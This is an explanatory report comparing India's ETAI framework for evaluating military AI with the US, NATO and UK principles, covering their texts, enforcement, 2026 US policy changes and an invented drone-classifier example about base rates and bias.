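# India's ETAI framework compared with US, NATO and UK military AI principles

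## What is ETAI, and how much of it is public?

Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) is an Indian framework for judging whether an AI system is fit for military use. India's defence leadership launched it on 17 October 2024, together with guidelines for the armed forces. It has five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. The United States, NATO and the United Kingdom published the texts of their own military AI principles between 2020 and 2022, but only official summaries of ETAI are public, which makes them harder to compare.

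The framework comes from the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the research arm of India's Ministry of Defence. DRDO's stated mission is self-reliance in critical defence technologies, and its laboratories design much of what the Indian forces use. In one monthly newsletter, DRDO (2024) reported a hypersonic missile test flight, a parachute that can land 9.5 tons of cargo, and a test site for submarine batteries. DRDO therefore builds many of the systems that evaluators might one day assess with ETAI.

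Armed forces write principles for AI because the usual ways of approving equipment work poorly for it. An engineer can read a conventional program line by line, but a machine-learning system learns its behaviour from training data. It can pass its tests and then fail in dust or snow, or against an opponent who has worked out how to fool it. People may die, and someone has to be legally accountable. By publishing principles, a defence ministry also tells suppliers what to build, and allies and the public what limits it accepts.

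### Principles, criteria, guidelines and directives

A principle names a quality that a system should have. For example, the British principle of reliability requires a system to be robust enough to "fulfil its intended design and deployment criteria", as worded in *Measuring Robustness*, a card from a British set on military AI ethics. Few people would object to that requirement, but it needs more detail before anyone could test a drone against it. The card discusses how to decide when a system is "suitably" robust.

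An evaluation criterion turns the quality into something an assessor can test and measure. For example, the European Defence Agency's *TAID Annex 02 Trustworthiness Properties* pairs each property with a definition and a metric. It defines reproducibility as the degree to which a team can start from the same inputs, repeat the same engineering process and end up with the same or a similar model. One suggested measure is the standard deviation.

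A guideline is advice on how to meet a criterion. For reproducibility, the advice might be to train the model several times and record how much the results differ. A directive is an order that officials inside the organisation have to follow, and it usually assigns duties to particular offices. Directive 3000.09, the US defence department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, is an example. Indian officials call ETAI a framework and guidelines, and nothing in their public statements makes it a directive.

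### The launch and the laboratory behind it

General Anil Chauhan, then Chief of Defence Staff and India's most senior military officer, launched ETAI in New Delhi with Samir V. Kamat, the chairman of DRDO. The main source for both the launch and the framework is a government press release of a few paragraphs, which DRDO (2024) reprinted in its daily news digest.

Chauhan said that recent conflicts had shown how AI is changing warfare, and that military AI systems had to work as intended and withstand attacks from adversaries. Kamat called reliability and robustness essential for preventing "mission failures and unintended consequences", and said that future operations would depend on AI that is reliable, robust, transparent and safe. Both men argued from military effectiveness. The release does not report either man mentioning civilians, the law of armed conflict or human control over weapons.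 But a press release condenses a speech into two or three sentences, so this is evidence of little beyond what the ministry wanted to stress that day.

Chauhan also congratulated the Scientific Analysis Group, a DRDO laboratory in Delhi, for developing the framework. The group mainly works on cryptology and computer security. According to DRDO's *Scientific Analysis Group (SAG)* page, it aims to be the world's finest laboratory in cryptology and information security, and its mission includes building tools to analyse security and IT products, and facilities for electronic probing and for analysing communication signals and protocols. AI is at least a related interest. Less than six weeks after the launch, the group signed a five-year research agreement with the National Institute of Technology in Delhi. DRDO listed AI and machine learning among the subjects, along with network security and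 post-quantum cryptography.

The release credits ETAI to DRDO's Scientific Analysis Group and does not mention DRDO's AI centre in Bengaluru. That centre looks like a closer match for the subject, since the charter on DRDO's *Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (CAIR)* page covers autonomous unmanned systems, command and control, and the dependability of AI in military use. Its staff may have helped, but there is no public evidence either way.

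The framework's emphasis may partly reflect who wrote it. People who test security products ask how an attacker would break them, and Chauhan's remark about adversaries fits that approach. This is an inference from the laboratory's work, since the group has not publicly explained how it chose the five principles.

### How the framework works

ETAI has three layers. The top layer is the five principles. The second is what the release calls "a comprehensive set of criteria" for evaluating trustworthy AI. The third is the guidelines, which contain specific measures a team should carry out in the "AI pipeline" to meet the criteria. The pipeline is the sequence of work that produces an AI system, from data collection through training and testing to deployment. DRDO has not said how many criteria there are or how it divides them among the principles.

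Suma Varughese, the DRDO director general then responsible for microelectronics, computing and cyber systems, described ETAI at the launch as a "risk-based assessment framework". The release does not define the phrase. In most regulation, it means checking systems more thoroughly the more harm their failure could do, so software that predicts when an aircraft part will wear out would face lighter scrutiny than software that helps choose targets. A security laboratory might use it to mean listing the ways a system could fail or an attacker could corrupt it, estimating how likely and how serious each is, and putting the effort where the danger is greatest. The two readings are compatible, but neither shows whether ETAI sorts systems into risk classes, who would do the sorting, or what happens to a system that falls short.

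The intended users are "developers & evaluators". Developers would consult the guidelines while building a system, and evaluators would use the criteria to judge it. The release does not mention commanders or operators, who decide whether to rely on a finished system in an operation.

DRDO has published no definitions of the five principles either, so the middle column below gives their ordinary meanings. The right-hand column gives everything in the launch release that helps explain each one.

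| Principle | Plain meaning (not DRDO's wording) | What officials said at the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and robustness | The system gives correct results in the conditions it was built for, and keeps performing when conditions change or an adversary interferes | Kamat: essential to prevent mission failures and unintended consequences |
| Safety and security | Its failures do not injure people or wreck equipment, and outsiders cannot tamper with it or steal it | Chauhan: systems must withstand adversaries' attacks. Kamat: AI must be safe |
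| Transparency | People can find out how the system works and why it gave a certain output | Kamat: AI must be transparent |
| Fairness | The system does not treat one group of people worse than another without good reason | Nothing beyond the name |
| Privacy | The system collects and reveals no more personal information than its task requires | Nothing beyond the name |

The last two rows matter most for a comparison because fairness and privacy can mean very different things in an army. Fairness might concern software that ranks candidates for promotion, or software that scans drone footage and mistakes the men of one community for fighters more often than the men of another. Mistakes of the second kind could decide who gets killed. Privacy could refer to soldiers' medical records, to the surveillance of civilians, or to a technical weakness of interest to a cryptology laboratory, in which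 an attacker queries a model and recovers some of its training data.

Even the better-explained principles have unclear boundaries. If an enemy paints a pattern on a truck so that an image classifier no longer recognises it, one evaluator would record a failure of robustness and another a failure of security. Good criteria settle such cases, and ETAI's may well do so.

### What the public record leaves out

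DRDO does not appear to have published the full text of either the framework or the guidelines. The accounts in circulation all go back to one press release from the ministry. The Week's *Defence ops to get smarter* (2024), published on the day of the launch, restates that announcement. IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, summarises the same release and does not link to a longer document. Gowri's *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) cites IndiaAI for the five principles and adds no detail about the criteria, although it was written for an Indian air power think tank, which might be expected to have better access.

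Any comparison with the American, NATO and British texts therefore sets a summary of ETAI beside full documents. A value missing from ETAI's five principles may still appear in the criteria, which outsiders cannot see. For example, the safety criteria could require that an operator be able to switch a system off, and the transparency criteria could require records of training data. Nor does the list show how demanding each principle is. "Fairness" could involve a strict test with numerical thresholds or only a single sentence of encouragement.

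Varughese said that ETAI's principles, criteria and measures apply equally to other sectors, although DRDO had developed them specifically for defence. If that is accurate, the criteria probably are not mostly rules about weapons, since a hospital or a bank would have no use for a test of whether a system can tell a soldier from a civilian. ETAI is also intended for developers and evaluators and was written by a security laboratory, which suggests an engineering document. The criteria may still include a few on human control or the law of armed conflict, but a long treatment of these subjects is less likely.

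### Official status and evidence of use

Indian officials have not been consistent about whether ETAI is finished. They launched it in October 2024, but in 2025 the government wrote in its *UNSG Submission*, a paper for the UN secretary-general on military AI, that India "is developing" a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in the defence sector. The paper lists the same five principles as ETAI in the same order, so it must refer to ETAI. In February 2026 Chandrika Kaushik, a director general at DRDO, said that the organisation had already developed it, according to Asianet Newsable's *DRDO DG calls for indigenous AI, warns against foreign models in defence*. On 21 October 2026 Kamaljeet Sehrawat, a member of India's lower house of parliament, told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that India "has developed a domestic framework". IANS reported this under a headline that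 still used the present tense, *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026).

The 2025 wording could be careless drafting, or it could mean that DRDO was revising ETAI or still filling in the criteria after the launch. The government has not explained it. Since officials described ETAI as complete both before and after the 2025 wording appeared, the safest reading is that a version has existed since October 2024 and that DRDO may have kept working on it.

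ETAI is easy to confuse with at least two similar documents. India Strategic's *Enhancement of Capabilities of AI Technology* reports that before ETAI's launch, Ajay Bhatt, a junior defence minister, told the upper house of parliament that the government had issued an AI framework and guidelines for DRDO's own projects and programmes. ETAI differs at least in its stated audience, since its full title ends with "for the Armed Forces". In February 2026, Kaushik mentioned another document, a set of guidelines for validating and verifying AI systems. Verification normally means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does the job its users need. Both overlap with what an ETAI evaluator would do. Kaushik said ETAI was about building resilience into AI-enabled systems, but did not explain how it relates to the guidelines.

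There is very little evidence that anyone has used ETAI. Varughese said in 2024 that DRDO would play a key role in implementing it. Kaushik told reporters in 2026 that DRDO was putting AI into almost every system it develops, wherever there is data to analyse, and that AI was reaching the battlefield. But she named no system that had gone through an ETAI assessment, and neither did Sehrawat at the UN. Gowri notes that India revised its defence procurement rules in April 2024, six months before ETAI's launch, to cover projects whose main product is AI, but does not report any requirement in them to apply ETAI. Gowri also describes Indian defence AI governance in general as relying on internal practice, without enforceable rules.

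The lack of public references to ETAI is weak evidence that it is unused. Evaluation frameworks are applied through tenders, contracts and test reports, many of which are secret, and officials seldom mention these documents in speeches. For now, only people inside the ministry can know whether ETAI has ever delayed, changed or stopped an Indian military AI system.

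## What do the US, NATO and UK texts require, and do they still apply?

The US and UK have issued binding rules for carrying out their principles. NATO reaffirmed its principles in 2024, and the UK Ministry of Defence was still building on its own in late 2025. It is less clear whether the US principles still apply. The Trump administration does not appear to have formally withdrawn the 2020 principles, but in 2026 it redefined "responsible AI" without mentioning them and ordered a rewrite of the directive that makes them binding on weapons.

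### The American principles of 2020

Mark Esper, then the US defence secretary, adopted five principles for AI in a memorandum of 21 February 2020. They apply to all of the Department of Defense's AI, from office software to missiles. The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) contains their full text.

| Principle | What the department undertakes | Key wording |
|---|---|---|
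| Responsible | Staff use judgment and care, and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" |
| Equitable | The department works to reduce bias | "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias" |
| Traceable | Relevant staff understand the technology, how engineers built it and how it operates | "transparent and auditable methodologies" |
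| Reliable | Each capability has a stated use, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness in that use throughout its life | "explicit, well-defined uses" |
| Governable | Systems can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can be switched off if they misbehave | "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" |

The equitable principle covers only unintended bias. A promise to remove all bias would make no sense, because targeting software has to treat a tank differently from a bus. The reliable principle ties testing to a stated use. If the navy tests a system for spotting small boats in the Persian Gulf, the results don't show that it will work in the Arctic. The governable principle requires a way to shut a system down, but leaves open whether a person or the system itself must do it. Two of the five principles use "appropriate" without defining how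 much judgment or understanding is enough.

The principles do not assign tasks to particular offices. The department did that later, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report published on 14 October 2026 by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit body. In 2021 the deputy secretary of defence set six "tenets" for putting the principles into practice. In 2022 the department divided the tenets into 64 lines of work and assigned each to an office.

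### Directive 3000.09

A stricter text, Directive 3000.09, covers weapons. The department first issued it in 2012 and reissued it on 25 January 2023. Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the core did not change. Michael Horowitz, the official who led the revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Inside Defense.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A drone sent to find and attack any tank of a given model in an area would therefore be autonomous. The directive does not cover cyber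 capabilities, mines, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons.

The directive's central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. A commander might exercise judgment by deciding where a weapon may search, for how long and for what. The directive sets conditions and a procedure but does not ban particular kinds of weapon, though Lawfare noted that many people, including some inside the department, have believed it does.

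Testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator for more input. Operators need controls they can readily understand, feedback on what the system is doing, and clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour and retest after software changes to check that safety features still work.

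These requirements do not mean that risk must be as low as possible. The Department of Defense defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and notes that a weapon that never engaged a target would carry the lowest risk.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the forces receive them. The first review is by the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that there are plans for testing, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. For the second review, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research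 and engineering. The officials then require test evidence, trained operators, a finished legal review, and proof that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. If a later version has substantially different algorithms, targets or operating conditions, it may need both reviews again.

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
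- systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attack, under an operator's supervision;
- systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, also under supervision;
- systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some electronic attack.

The last three exemptions apply only to weapons aimed at equipment. An autonomous weapon meant to attack people therefore needs the review, unless the deputy secretary of defence waives it because of urgent military need. The waiver covers only the review, so the rules on human judgment and testing still apply, as they do to exempt weapons.

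It is hard to tell how much the review has constrained anyone. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through it, according to Lawfare. Developers may have avoided building weapons that would need review, or designed their weapons to fit the exemptions.

The 2023 reissue of the directive strengthened the 2020 principles' legal standing inside the department. Any use of AI in an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must be consistent with them, and the senior officials check this at both reviews. Commanders must also follow them in the field. The directive requires two offices to write "concrete, testable requirements" for the principles, a purpose similar to the one ETAI's criteria are meant to serve in India. The directive does not cover planning software or intelligence analysis, so the principles have no such legal backing there.

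### What changed in Washington in 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of what the administration now called the Department of War, issued a strategy memo for turning it into an "AI-first" fighting force. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", the Department of War (2026) redefined "Responsible AI". The department would avoid models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and models whose makers restrict lawful military uses. Neither idea is among the five principles of 2020. Hegseth did not name those principles, but he told the department's chief AI officer to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo.

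He also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days, or by early July. Under such a clause, a supplier cannot forbid a use the law allows. Anthropic, a US AI company, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The department responded with what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls unprecedented coercive actions. The clause makes the department's own rules more important, because they may be the only limit on a use that no statute forbids. It also raises the question of who decides what is lawful, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* treats as still open.

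Two other passages in the January memo are relevant to weapons. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also created a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive requirements that are not in statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the board may be able to waive its requirements. This is unclear from the memo, and under the directive only the deputy secretary can waive the senior review.

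On 5 June President Trump signed a broader order for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it defines each term:

| Term | Definition in NSPM-11, paraphrased | Nearest principle of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | Reliable |
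| Robust | Keeps up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended conditions | Reliable, though that principle covers only defined uses |
| Steerable | People can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives | None |
| Controllable | People can monitor its operation and results, and correct it as needed | Governable |

The robustness requirement is stronger than anything in the 2020 text because it also covers conditions a system was not built for. Controllability is looser than governability because its definition covers correcting a system without singling out switching it off. Traceability has no equivalent among the four terms.

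The memorandum covers responsibility and bias in a separate passage on accountability. Commanders and agency heads remain answerable for ensuring that AI respects civil liberties and the privacy of American citizens. The memorandum also forbids agencies to use AI to embed "ideological bias", whereas the older equitable principle concerns unintended bias. A face-recognition system that makes more mistakes with women than with men could fail the equitable principle without containing any ideological bias.

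Trump gave the department 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a new Directive 3000.09, and ordered yearly reviews after that. In late July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) described the update as still pending. There is no clear public evidence that the department has issued it since, although a revision could have attracted little notice. Unless a new text has replaced it, the 2023 directive and its principles remain in force.

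The 2020 principles therefore do not appear to have been repealed. NSPM-11 cancels a national security memorandum on AI from the Biden administration and its associated guidance, but the White House did not mention Esper's principles, which predate that memorandum by four years. As late as October 2026, GAO still defined Responsible AI as the department's approach to implementing them. The greater threat to them is the order that all older policy conform to NSPM-11. When the department rewrites Directive 3000.09, it can drop the paragraph that lists the principles without announcing their withdrawal.

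Practice was uneven in any case. GAO's auditors surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including systems that identify targets, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the 2021 tenets. But four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, called the tenets a memo, "not a department instruction", in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that promotes the tenets was authorised to have ten staff in 2023 and had three by February 2026. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some at an early stage, so it is better evidence of weak enforcement than of how often projects fall short.

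Congress may write some of the rules into law. A Senate committee's defence bill for 2027 would put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in statute, Arms Control Today reported. A future secretary could not then delete it. The House committee's version would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Both bills were committee drafts, and provisions often disappear before a defence bill passes.

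### NATO's six principles

NATO's defence ministers adopted six Principles of Responsible Use in October 2021, as part of the alliance's first AI strategy. NATO released only a summary of the strategy, but the summary defines each principle.

- **Lawfulness.** Allies develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and human rights law where they apply.
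- **Responsibility and accountability.** People use appropriate judgment and care, and it is clear which humans are responsible.
- **Explainability and traceability.** Relevant people can understand and review an application, with checks at NATO or national level.
- **Reliability.** Each application has a well-defined use, and allies test its safety, security and robustness in that use throughout its life.
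- **Governability.** People can interact with a system appropriately, detect unintended consequences, and disengage or deactivate it if it misbehaves.
- **Bias mitigation.** Allies take active steps to minimise unintended bias in applications and in data.

Much of the NATO text repeats the US text of 2020 with small changes. The main addition is lawfulness. None of the five US headings covers the law of war, although Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews and compliance with it. NATO also added robustness and human-machine interaction to its definitions, and named datasets as a source of bias.

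NATO's revised strategy of July 2024 kept all six principles. Allies revised it mainly because of generative AI and its use in disinformation. They also called for a network of test facilities across the alliance, so that each ally could have more confidence in systems the others had tested.

NATO set up its Data and AI Review Board in October 2022 to help allies apply the principles. National representatives on the board share their practices. At its first meeting, in February 2023, the board began work on a certification standard that companies and military institutions could use to check AI projects against the principles, and aimed to finish it by the end of that year. NATO mostly relies on persuasion to get members to follow the principles. Members buy and approve their own weapons, so a government that ignored the principles would face criticism from allies, but the board could not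 veto its decisions.

Neither Hegseth's strategy nor NSPM-11 mentions NATO's principles, which the United States agreed to in 2021 and again in 2024. Even if the department drops the 2020 list, the United States would still be politically committed to very similar wording unless it also withdrew from the NATO principles.

### The British policy and its named officers

The UK's Ministry of Defence published *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* in June 2022, which sets out five principles. Human-centricity requires officials to assess a system's effects on people, good and bad, over its whole life. Responsibility requires clear human accountability and defined means of human control. Understanding requires that the relevant people can make sense of a system and its outputs, and that designers build in ways for them to do so. Bias and harm mitigation covers bias and unexpected harms, including any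 that appear after a system learns or moves to a new task. Reliability requires systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

Human-centricity is the most unusual of the five principles because it starts from the people a system affects, who might be civilians near a target or analysts whose jobs it changes. A system that worked perfectly could therefore, in theory, still fail to meet this principle.

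On weapons, the ministry insisted on "context-appropriate human involvement" wherever a system identifies, selects and attacks targets. That could mean supervising the system in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand. A ship's defences against incoming missiles may have seconds to react, so requiring a person to approve each shot could make them useless. The phrase is about as flexible as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment" and has the same weakness, since a government can call almost any arrangement appropriate. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) narrows it a little by tying the necessary involvement to each person's legal obligations and role, from development to use.

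In November 2024 the ministry turned the principles into internal rules with Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. Each part of the defence establishment then nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer, covering 17 organisations that include the army, the navy, the air force, the defence science laboratory and the nuclear weapons establishment. Each officer must make sure their organisation has processes for dealing with every principle, and submits a yearly statement backed by auditable evidence.

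These British officers answer for whether their organisation has a working system of checks on AI. They do not test or certify systems, or decide whether to deploy them. The Ministry of Defence calls the role "strategic and facilitative". Managers closer to the project handle most risks and pass the serious ones upward. The American review, by contrast, makes three officials answer for a particular weapon. The British role covers far more kinds of AI, including office software, but the officers are further from any single decision to use force.

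In its summary of the first round of statements, the ministry described its work on responsible AI as at a "formative stage", with gaps in skills, data management and governance. More than half of the organisations had introduced AI ethics guidance and training, while a minority were not yet using AI. The army wanted governance that was not "overly bureaucratic". The ministry was assessing itself and did not publish the statements, so outsiders cannot check how strictly any officer applied the rules or whether one ever held up a project.

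## Which principles do the four share, and which are missing from ETAI's list?

All four lists cover reliability, security, some form of transparency, and fairness or the reduction of bias. Only ETAI makes privacy one of its named principles. It has no heading for responsibility, which the other three include, and it lacks governability, the ability to switch off a system that isn't working as intended. Neither ETAI's list nor the five American principles mention lawfulness.

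### Counting principles

Whether a principle counts as missing depends partly on whether a researcher looks only at the named principles or also at the text explaining them. *Towards Responsible AI in Defence* (Anand and Deng, 2023), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, searched 193 states for official AI principles and found them in 26. Only the United States and the United Kingdom had written theirs for defence. The study counted a value if a state made it a separate principle or mentioned it while explaining another one. Avoiding bias appeared in 25 of the 26 sets, explainability in 21, safety in 20, human oversight in 19, responsibility and compliance with law in 18 each, and privacy in 17. ETAI did not exist yet, so the study used a civilian document for India.

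Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, compared the United States with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK. She found that all of their approaches require military AI to comply with existing law and people to remain central to decisions and answerable for them. She wrote before NATO and the UK adopted their principles, and she left out autonomous weapons. She also warned against treating a missing principle as a disagreement. For example, she considered compliance with the law implicit in all five American principles.

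The table below separates headline principles from values that appear only within another principle, as both studies did. This puts ETAI at a disadvantage because DRDO has not published explanations of its principles, which could have included other values. "Absent" in the ETAI column therefore means only that the value is not one of the five published headings.

| Value | ETAI (2024) | US (2020) | NATO (2021) | UK (2022) |
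|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability and robustness | Headline | Headline: reliable (does not name robustness) | Headline: reliability | Headline: reliability |
| Safety and security | Headline | Part of reliable | Part of reliability | Security is part of reliability; safety is mostly part of bias and harm mitigation |
| Transparency or traceability | Headline: transparency | Headline: traceable | Headline: explainability and traceability | Headline: understanding |
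| Fairness or bias | Headline: fairness | Headline: equitable | Headline: bias mitigation | Headline: bias and harm mitigation |
| Privacy | Headline | Absent | Absent | Part of bias and harm mitigation, and of reliability |
| Responsibility | Absent | Headline | Headline, with accountability | Headline |
| Governability | Absent | Headline | Headline | Part of responsibility, as human control |
| Lawfulness | Absent | Absent | Headline | Absent from the five, but in their preamble |
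| Human-centricity | Absent | Absent | Absent | Headline |

### Similar words, different requirements

"Transparency" is the hardest term to match across the lists. Anand and Deng split it into explainability (the relevant people can understand an output or how the system reached it), traceability (there are records to audit) and information sharing (people know when AI is involved in a decision). ETAI's one-word heading could mean any or all of these.

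The strongest requirements of the American "traceable" principle concern records. *A Closer Look*, an explainer from JAIC, then the US defence department's AI centre, applies the principle to data sources and design documents as well as methods. The principle does not clearly require anyone to explain a particular output. If a classifier labelled a lorry as a missile launcher, engineers might meet the principle by producing the training data and test records, even if they couldn't say why it had mislabelled the lorry.

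NATO puts explainability in its heading, but the definition beneath it is modest. Applications must be "appropriately understandable and transparent".

The British principle of "understanding" focuses more on the people who use a system. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), staff may need to know, depending on their role, where they should not use a system and how it might fail. The ministry accepts that some machine-learning systems are hard to explain fully, but requires that someone be able to audit such a system or its outputs well enough to satisfy whoever is accountable. It also wants suppliers, allied forces and civilians to have some understanding of its systems, but considers absolute transparency neither desirable nor feasible.

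Because DRDO wrote ETAI for developers and evaluators, its transparency criteria probably deal mainly with records and explanations that engineers can inspect. A system could meet such criteria even if the soldiers using it had never learned its limits, but it would not meet the British principle, which requires suitable training.

"Fairness" could require more than reducing unintended bias. If an army deliberately programmed its recruitment software to mark down applicants from one region, most people would call the software unfair. The American and NATO wording on bias would not cover this case because it addresses only unintended bias, although other rules might. Anand and Deng also group equal access to the benefits of AI with impartiality under fairness. Equal access makes sense for medical software but has little relevance to a missile.

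The three published texts also differ on bias. NATO names traits such as gender and ethnicity, while the American principle names none. One sentence in the British text is stricter because it sets a standard for results. It requires defence to ensure that its systems do not result in "unfair bias or discrimination", whereas the American and NATO principles only require effort. DRDO uses the broader word "fairness" but has not defined it, so the word does not show that Indian evaluators apply a stricter test.

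ETAI gives safety and security their own heading, while the American and NATO texts include them under reliability. The UK also includes security under reliability, but deals with safety mostly through harm mitigation and its existing safety regulations. ETAI's separate heading may reflect DRDO's emphasis, but it does not make the requirement stricter. NATO, for example, relies on its reliability principle when it commits members to protect their AI from manipulation and sabotage, and it recommends security audits that "stress-test" systems. The concern Chauhan raised at the ETAI launch about attacks by adversaries would fit easily under this principle.

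Privacy is more distinctive, since neither the US nor the NATO principles mention it. The UK text mentions it twice, once as a possible harm to people whose data a system holds and once alongside cybersecurity. But 17 of the 26 states in Anand and Deng's sample included privacy, and most of those lists were civilian or general. Stanley-Lockman found that allies differed in how far they applied civilian AI rules, including data protection law, to defence, and she named privacy as a difference to watch. ETAI's privacy heading may therefore come from general lists of what makes AI trustworthy, which would fit Varughese's remark that the framework also suits other sectors.

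### Properties of systems and duties of people

ETAI's five headings describe qualities of an AI system. An evaluator with access to the system, its data and its design records could test most of them without knowing who would command the unit using it. This is less true of fairness and privacy, which also depend on how people use the system.

The other lists include such qualities too, but they also assign duties to people. The American and NATO principles of responsibility govern how people behave. Under the British text, before taking responsibility for a system, an official must be satisfied that they can control it to a degree that matches its risks. Laboratory tests cannot show whether people have met these duties, because the evidence is in orders, job descriptions and training records.

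Lawfulness also depends on the circumstances in which a system is used. A weapon that cannot distinguish a fishing boat from a patrol boat might be lawful in waters closed to civilian traffic and unlawful outside a busy port. Lawyers can review the weapon in advance, but the commander still has to judge whether a particular attack is lawful.

Governability is partly a property of the machine and partly a human duty. An evaluator can test whether an off switch works, but someone must also be watching, with the authority and enough time to use it.

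ETAI's unpublished criteria could still quite plausibly cover control. The European Defence Agency, for example, lists controllability as a trustworthiness property, defined as letting a human or another external agent intervene in how a system functions. Responsibility is harder to turn into a system property, although an engineering checklist could require every project to name an accountable officer.

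Other Indian rules might also cover what ETAI leaves out. In 2025 India told the UN that human judgement and oversight were essential in military AI, and that international humanitarian law applied to it fully. The American list also omits lawfulness, but a separate US document, Directive 3000.09, requires legal reviews of weapons. It would be inconsistent to excuse the American omission but treat India's as indifference to the law.

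The objection rules out the claim that India does not require human control or accountability. But the American and British duties are easier to find and to connect to particular systems. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1*, for instance, bases its policy on "meaningful human control", which it links to human responsibility and accountability. India's statement to the UN is a diplomatic commitment, and no public document connects it to an ETAI evaluation. An Indian developer with only the five headings would learn what qualities to build into a system, but not who had to approve its use or answer for its mistakes.

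American policy moved closer to ETAI's engineering vocabulary in June 2026. Two of the four qualities that the White House required in NSPM-11, reliability and robustness, make up ETAI's first principle. The White House also defined AI security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems. That definition is standard in information security, the main field of the laboratory that wrote ETAI. The White House also gave the department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI, which serve a similar purpose to ETAI's criteria.

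The other two American terms, steerability and controllability, have no counterpart among ETAI's headings, and the American list does not include ETAI's fairness and transparency. NSPM-11 also places duties on commanders, while ETAI's headings do not.

### An invented example

Suppose a drone's classifier scans 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military. The classifier detects 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of civilian ones. It therefore flags 19 of the 20 military vehicles and 49 of the 980 civilian ones. Of its 68 alerts, 19 (about 28%) are correct.

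Its developers could truthfully call it 95% accurate, since it classifies 950 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly. But most of its alerts are wrong because so few of the vehicles on the road are military. If the developers had tested it on 500 military and 500 civilian vehicles, it would have raised 475 correct alerts and 25 false ones, so 95% of its alerts would have been right. That result would have badly misled the army about how the system would perform on this road.

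People applying any of the four frameworks should want to know how the classifier performs in the conditions where it will be used, and whether its error rate differs between groups. Suppose herders own 200 of the civilian vehicles and account for 39 of the 49 false alarms. Although the overall false-alarm rate is 5%, the system would wrongly flag about 20% of the herders' vehicles and only about 1% of everyone else's.

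Under ETAI, an evaluator would probably also check whether camouflage or dust lowered the detection rate, whether an enemy could tamper with the software, and whether engineers could find out why it flagged a particular vehicle. On privacy, the evaluator might ask how long the drone stored footage of the 980 civilian vehicles. ETAI's published headings do not specify who may act on an alert, or whether that person must look at the vehicle first.

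An official applying the 2020 US principles would start with the system's stated use. An alert that is right 28% of the time could be useful if it only tells an analyst where to look, but it would be a very poor reason to fire a missile. The official would also check how much judgment the operator had to exercise and whether someone could shut the system down if false alarms rose. If the classifier were part of a weapon, the rules on human judgment and testing in Directive 3000.09 would also apply. The five principles don't cover legal review or the drivers' privacy, which fall under other rules.

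NATO's principle of lawfulness would require attackers to follow the rule of distinction, which means telling military targets from civilian objects. If a crew attacked every flagged vehicle without checking, about 72% of the vehicles it hit would be civilian. Under NATO's principles, each member government would decide what checks its crews had to make and whether to approve the system.

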